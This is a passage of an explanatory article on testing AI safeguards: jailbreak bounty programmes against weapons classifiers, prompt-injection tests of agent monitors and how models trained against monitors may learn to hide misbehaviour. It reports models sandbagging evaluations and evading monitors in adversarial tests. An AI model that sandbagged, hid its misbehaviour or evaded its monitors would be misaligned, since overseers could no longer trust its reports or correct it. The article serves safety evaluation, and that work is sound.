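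A short test can miss attacks that succeed with more time, as Anthropic's public test in February 2025 showed. The company invited people to try to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that worked across the questions.

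In some ways the participants had an easier task than real attackers would. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and fix weaknesses as it found them. But real attackers can take longer than a week, and they have no reason to report a success.

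A developer can make repeated attempts less useful by responding to the user's record as well as the latest message. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A flagged attacker then has to get past a stricter model, but may be able to open another account.

Planted instructions share features with both of Sommer and Paxson's categories. An attacker may choose victims indiscriminately, for example by leaving instructions in a software package that thousands of agents will read, but can also install the same agent and prepare carefully before publishing anything. On a network, careful preparation was usually worth the effort only against a valuable target, but with a widely used agent that effort is spread over every victim.

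### What a sound test requires

An adaptive test pays people to find what a detector misses, and tells them enough about it to make a serious attempt. Testing with a fixed list of attacks is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it answers a different question. When Anthropic tested its first weapons classifiers on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. That doesn't mean only 4.4% of attackers would succeed. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 90% chance of at least one success:

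$$1 - 0.956^{50} \approx 0.89$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and getting one forbidden answer is easier than finding a universal jailbreak. An attacker can choose what to try next based on earlier results, which a fixed list of test attacks can't represent.

In later tests, Cunningham and colleagues gave outside participants access to a guarded model and asked them to find one strategy that would work on eight questions about weapons. The researchers first had an unguarded model answer each question and turned its answer into a list of key details. An attack succeeded on a question if the guarded model's answer scored at least half as well against the list as the unguarded model's. The researchers counted an attack that succeeded on more than five questions as a high-risk vulnerability.

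The maximum reward ranged from \$25,000 to \$35,000. In the later rounds, Anthropic paid more for universal attacks than for those that worked on fewer questions. It also gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria. This improved their submissions, and attackers who waste less time on bad ideas test the detector more thoroughly.

To compare systems, the researchers divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries. They counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some people might have been using the free access for other work. Including their queries would have made a system look more robust than it was.

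The test should cover the whole product, because a test of the classifier alone would miss bugs in the surrounding software. Cunningham and colleagues found that such bugs could create effective jailbreaks even if the classifier was sound.

After a repair, the developer needs to retest the system with attacks that weren't used to make the repair. One person's attacks tend to resemble each other, so splitting them at random between repair and retesting would make the repair look better than it is. For this reason, when Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on a collection of old jailbreaks, they used only those from participants whose conversations had never been used in training. Attackers should also get a new chance to break the repaired system, because held-out attacks from an old collection don't test it against new ideas.

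### Results for the weapons classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues tested four generations of Anthropic's weapons classifiers this way. The last column of the table gives 95% intervals, calculated assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
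| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The intervals are wide because the counts are so small. For the final system, the upper limit is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding one vulnerability or none. If $\mu$ is the expected number of findings,

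$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu) = 0.025, \qquad \mu \approx 5.57$$

Dividing 5.57 by 0.198 million queries gives a limit of about 28 per million. The oldest system's measured rate, 18.7 per million, is well below that. If the oldest and final systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time.

The three newer systems all judge an answer together with its question, and the evidence for this shared feature is somewhat stronger. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the oldest system, a result this good would occur about 4% of the time. The improvement over the oldest design is therefore probably real, but the test can't rank the three newer designs. To lower the upper limit on the final system's vulnerability rate to 10 per million queries, testers would have needed to find only one vulnerability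 in about 560,000 queries.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. A participant may send thousands of queries while developing one idea, so the 198,000 queries are not independent attempts. Conditions also changed between tests, since the systems guarded different Claude models and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before testing the cascade and the final system. Giving participants practice questions would have made the later systems easier to break. Paying less for partial attacks may have reduced the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found, because an attack that works on six of the eight questions still counts as one.

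The time each attack took doesn't clearly rank the systems either. Participants found four attacks on the oldest system that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each by their own reports. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30. Participants spent a total of about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. But 30 hours is less than a week's work for one person, so the low rate per query doesn't mean that a serious attack needs a large organisation.

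The prize programme also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a programme finds no jailbreak, that result applies only to attackers with about the same skill, time and equipment as the participants. The paper reports no comparable success against the final system, but doesn't describe how hard experts tried to break it.

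### Repairing auto mode and retesting it

Apollo Research's work on auto mode, described earlier, included the retest that a sound evaluation needs. According to its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the company also ran existing benchmarks, as well as tests in which the attack could develop during the session. Anthropic describes the project as a two-week pilot.

The repairs reduced auto mode's overall miss rate from 12% to 7%. On the held-back attacks, they fixed about half of the earlier misses but lost about 2% of the earlier catches. If auto mode had originally missed 12% of these attacks too, its new miss rate on them would be

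$$0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.88 \times 0.02 \approx 7.8\%$$

The repair would then have caused nearly a quarter of the remaining misses. A developer who retested only the earlier misses would overlook these new misses and calculate a miss rate of 6%.

Apollo ran the same held-back attacks before and after the repairs, so the retest doesn't show how auto mode would do against someone who adapted to the repairs. Anthropic also didn't report whether the stronger classifier raised more false alarms, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from recognising unsafe actions more accurately and how much from blocking more actions in general.

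Apollo points out that a monitor can step in when an agent introduces a risky change, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. If an agent writes a dangerous script and the monitor blocks it only when the agent tries to run it, a test that scores each step separately would record a miss followed by a catch, although no harm was done. Testers should therefore decide beforehand what counts as stopping an attack.

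Apollo expects to repeat such tests when a developer releases a new monitor or when the monitored models become more dangerous. Apollo sells a monitoring product, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but drift is still a good reason to repeat the tests.

### When none of 720 attacks succeeded

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection. The testers wrote 72 scenarios containing planted instructions meant to make an agent do something irreversible and harmful, such as leaking private data, and ran each scenario ten times. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

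This is very weak evidence about the detector, because almost none of the attacks worked without it. When the testers turned off auto mode, the average success rate was 0.09%. If that is an average over three models with 720 attempts each, two of the 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had about two attacks to stop. Even with a detector that did nothing, there would be about a one in seven chance that another 2,160 attempts would all fail.

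The attacks also weren't adapted to any of the systems in the test, because Trajectory Labs had tuned them against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a real attacker would tune the attacks against the current model with auto mode switched on. Anthropic says the results are best understood as a measurement of the underlying models.

The effective sample is also smaller than 720, because the ten runs of each scenario are related. If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4%, since none succeeded. But there may be as few as 72 independent cases, which would raise the limit to about 4%.

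The same test's results for OpenAI's model are more informative about a detector, because more of the attacks worked on that model. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's Auto-review. Successes fell from 137 to 42, so Auto-review seems to have prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Auto-review may have let more attacks through than auto mode did only because there were more for it to stop. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may already be out of date.

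Willison responded to the result by asking for more independent confirmation. Testers could learn more about auto mode itself by sending harmful actions directly to its classifier, as Fokou did with his validator, or by using a weaker agent that often follows planted instructions. Either approach would give the detector enough attacks to measure its miss rate.

The same confusion can affect jailbreak tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in the model's own refusals, but it doesn't show whether the separate classifiers around the model have become harder to get past.

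### When the monitored model adapts

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If developers lower the score whenever a safety monitor flags an attempt, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. Training rewards both kinds of behaviour because the monitor can't distinguish them.

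This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a model misbehaves visibly in 100 of every 1,000 tasks and in ways the monitor misses in another 10. Training eliminates 95 of the visible cases but none of the hidden ones. Total misbehaviour falls from 110 tasks to 15, but the monitor now misses 10 of those 15, so its miss rate rises from 9% to 67%. If 20 of the 95 cases had become hidden instead of disappearing, the monitor would miss 30 of 35, and the developer would still see only five flags.

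A developer who trains against one monitor therefore needs another way to check the result that is kept out of training. The same reasoning supports withholding attacks from the people who repair a classifier.

The risk is especially serious for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working on a task. If graders reward harmless-looking reasoning, the model may learn to write it whatever it goes on to do. Hiding the chain of thought from graders avoids this direct pressure, but it is easy to get wrong. OpenAI found that some graders could see the reasoning while several recent models were being trained. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

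In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI measured how much incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour appeared in its chain of thought. OpenAI tested this in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it gave the model a reason to evade the monitor.

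OpenAI reports that in the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Because Astra was pushed to evade monitors in these tests, the results don't show that it tries to do so in normal use.

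OpenAI's overview doesn't give a cause for the decline, so it isn't evidence that training against a monitor taught Astra to conceal things. The model's design could also be the cause. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra's architecture produces much less legible internal traces than its predecessor's. If that explains the decline, a monitor could become less useful even if the developer never trained against it.

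A drop in monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI says Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the monitor caught the same share of misbehaviour in both models, Astra misbehaved about half as often. If it caught 80% in GPT-5.6 Sol but 40% in Astra, both misbehaved about equally often. OpenAI's other evaluations also found Astra better aligned, so at least some of the improvement is probably real, but the number of flags alone doesn't show how much.

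Anthropic's 2026 incidents are mildly reassuring about current behaviour. Its models took misaligned actions during cybersecurity exercises, but Anthropic says they never tried to conceal the evidence and in some cases tried to stop the task. This is limited evidence, because only a few incidents are known and one that a model successfully concealed would be less likely to be among them.

A monitor that reads only actions, such as auto mode's classifier, doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning being honest. It could still miss a harmful action that looked routine, and training the agent against the monitor's verdicts could make such actions more common. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, and says it needs ways to check alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

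Tests of whether a model can evade its monitor also go out of date quickly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this limitation as reassuring for safety. By September, according to Forkast's account of the system card, the score for controlling chains of thought had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. A developer relying on the earlier finding would have needed to repeat the test before releasing the next model.
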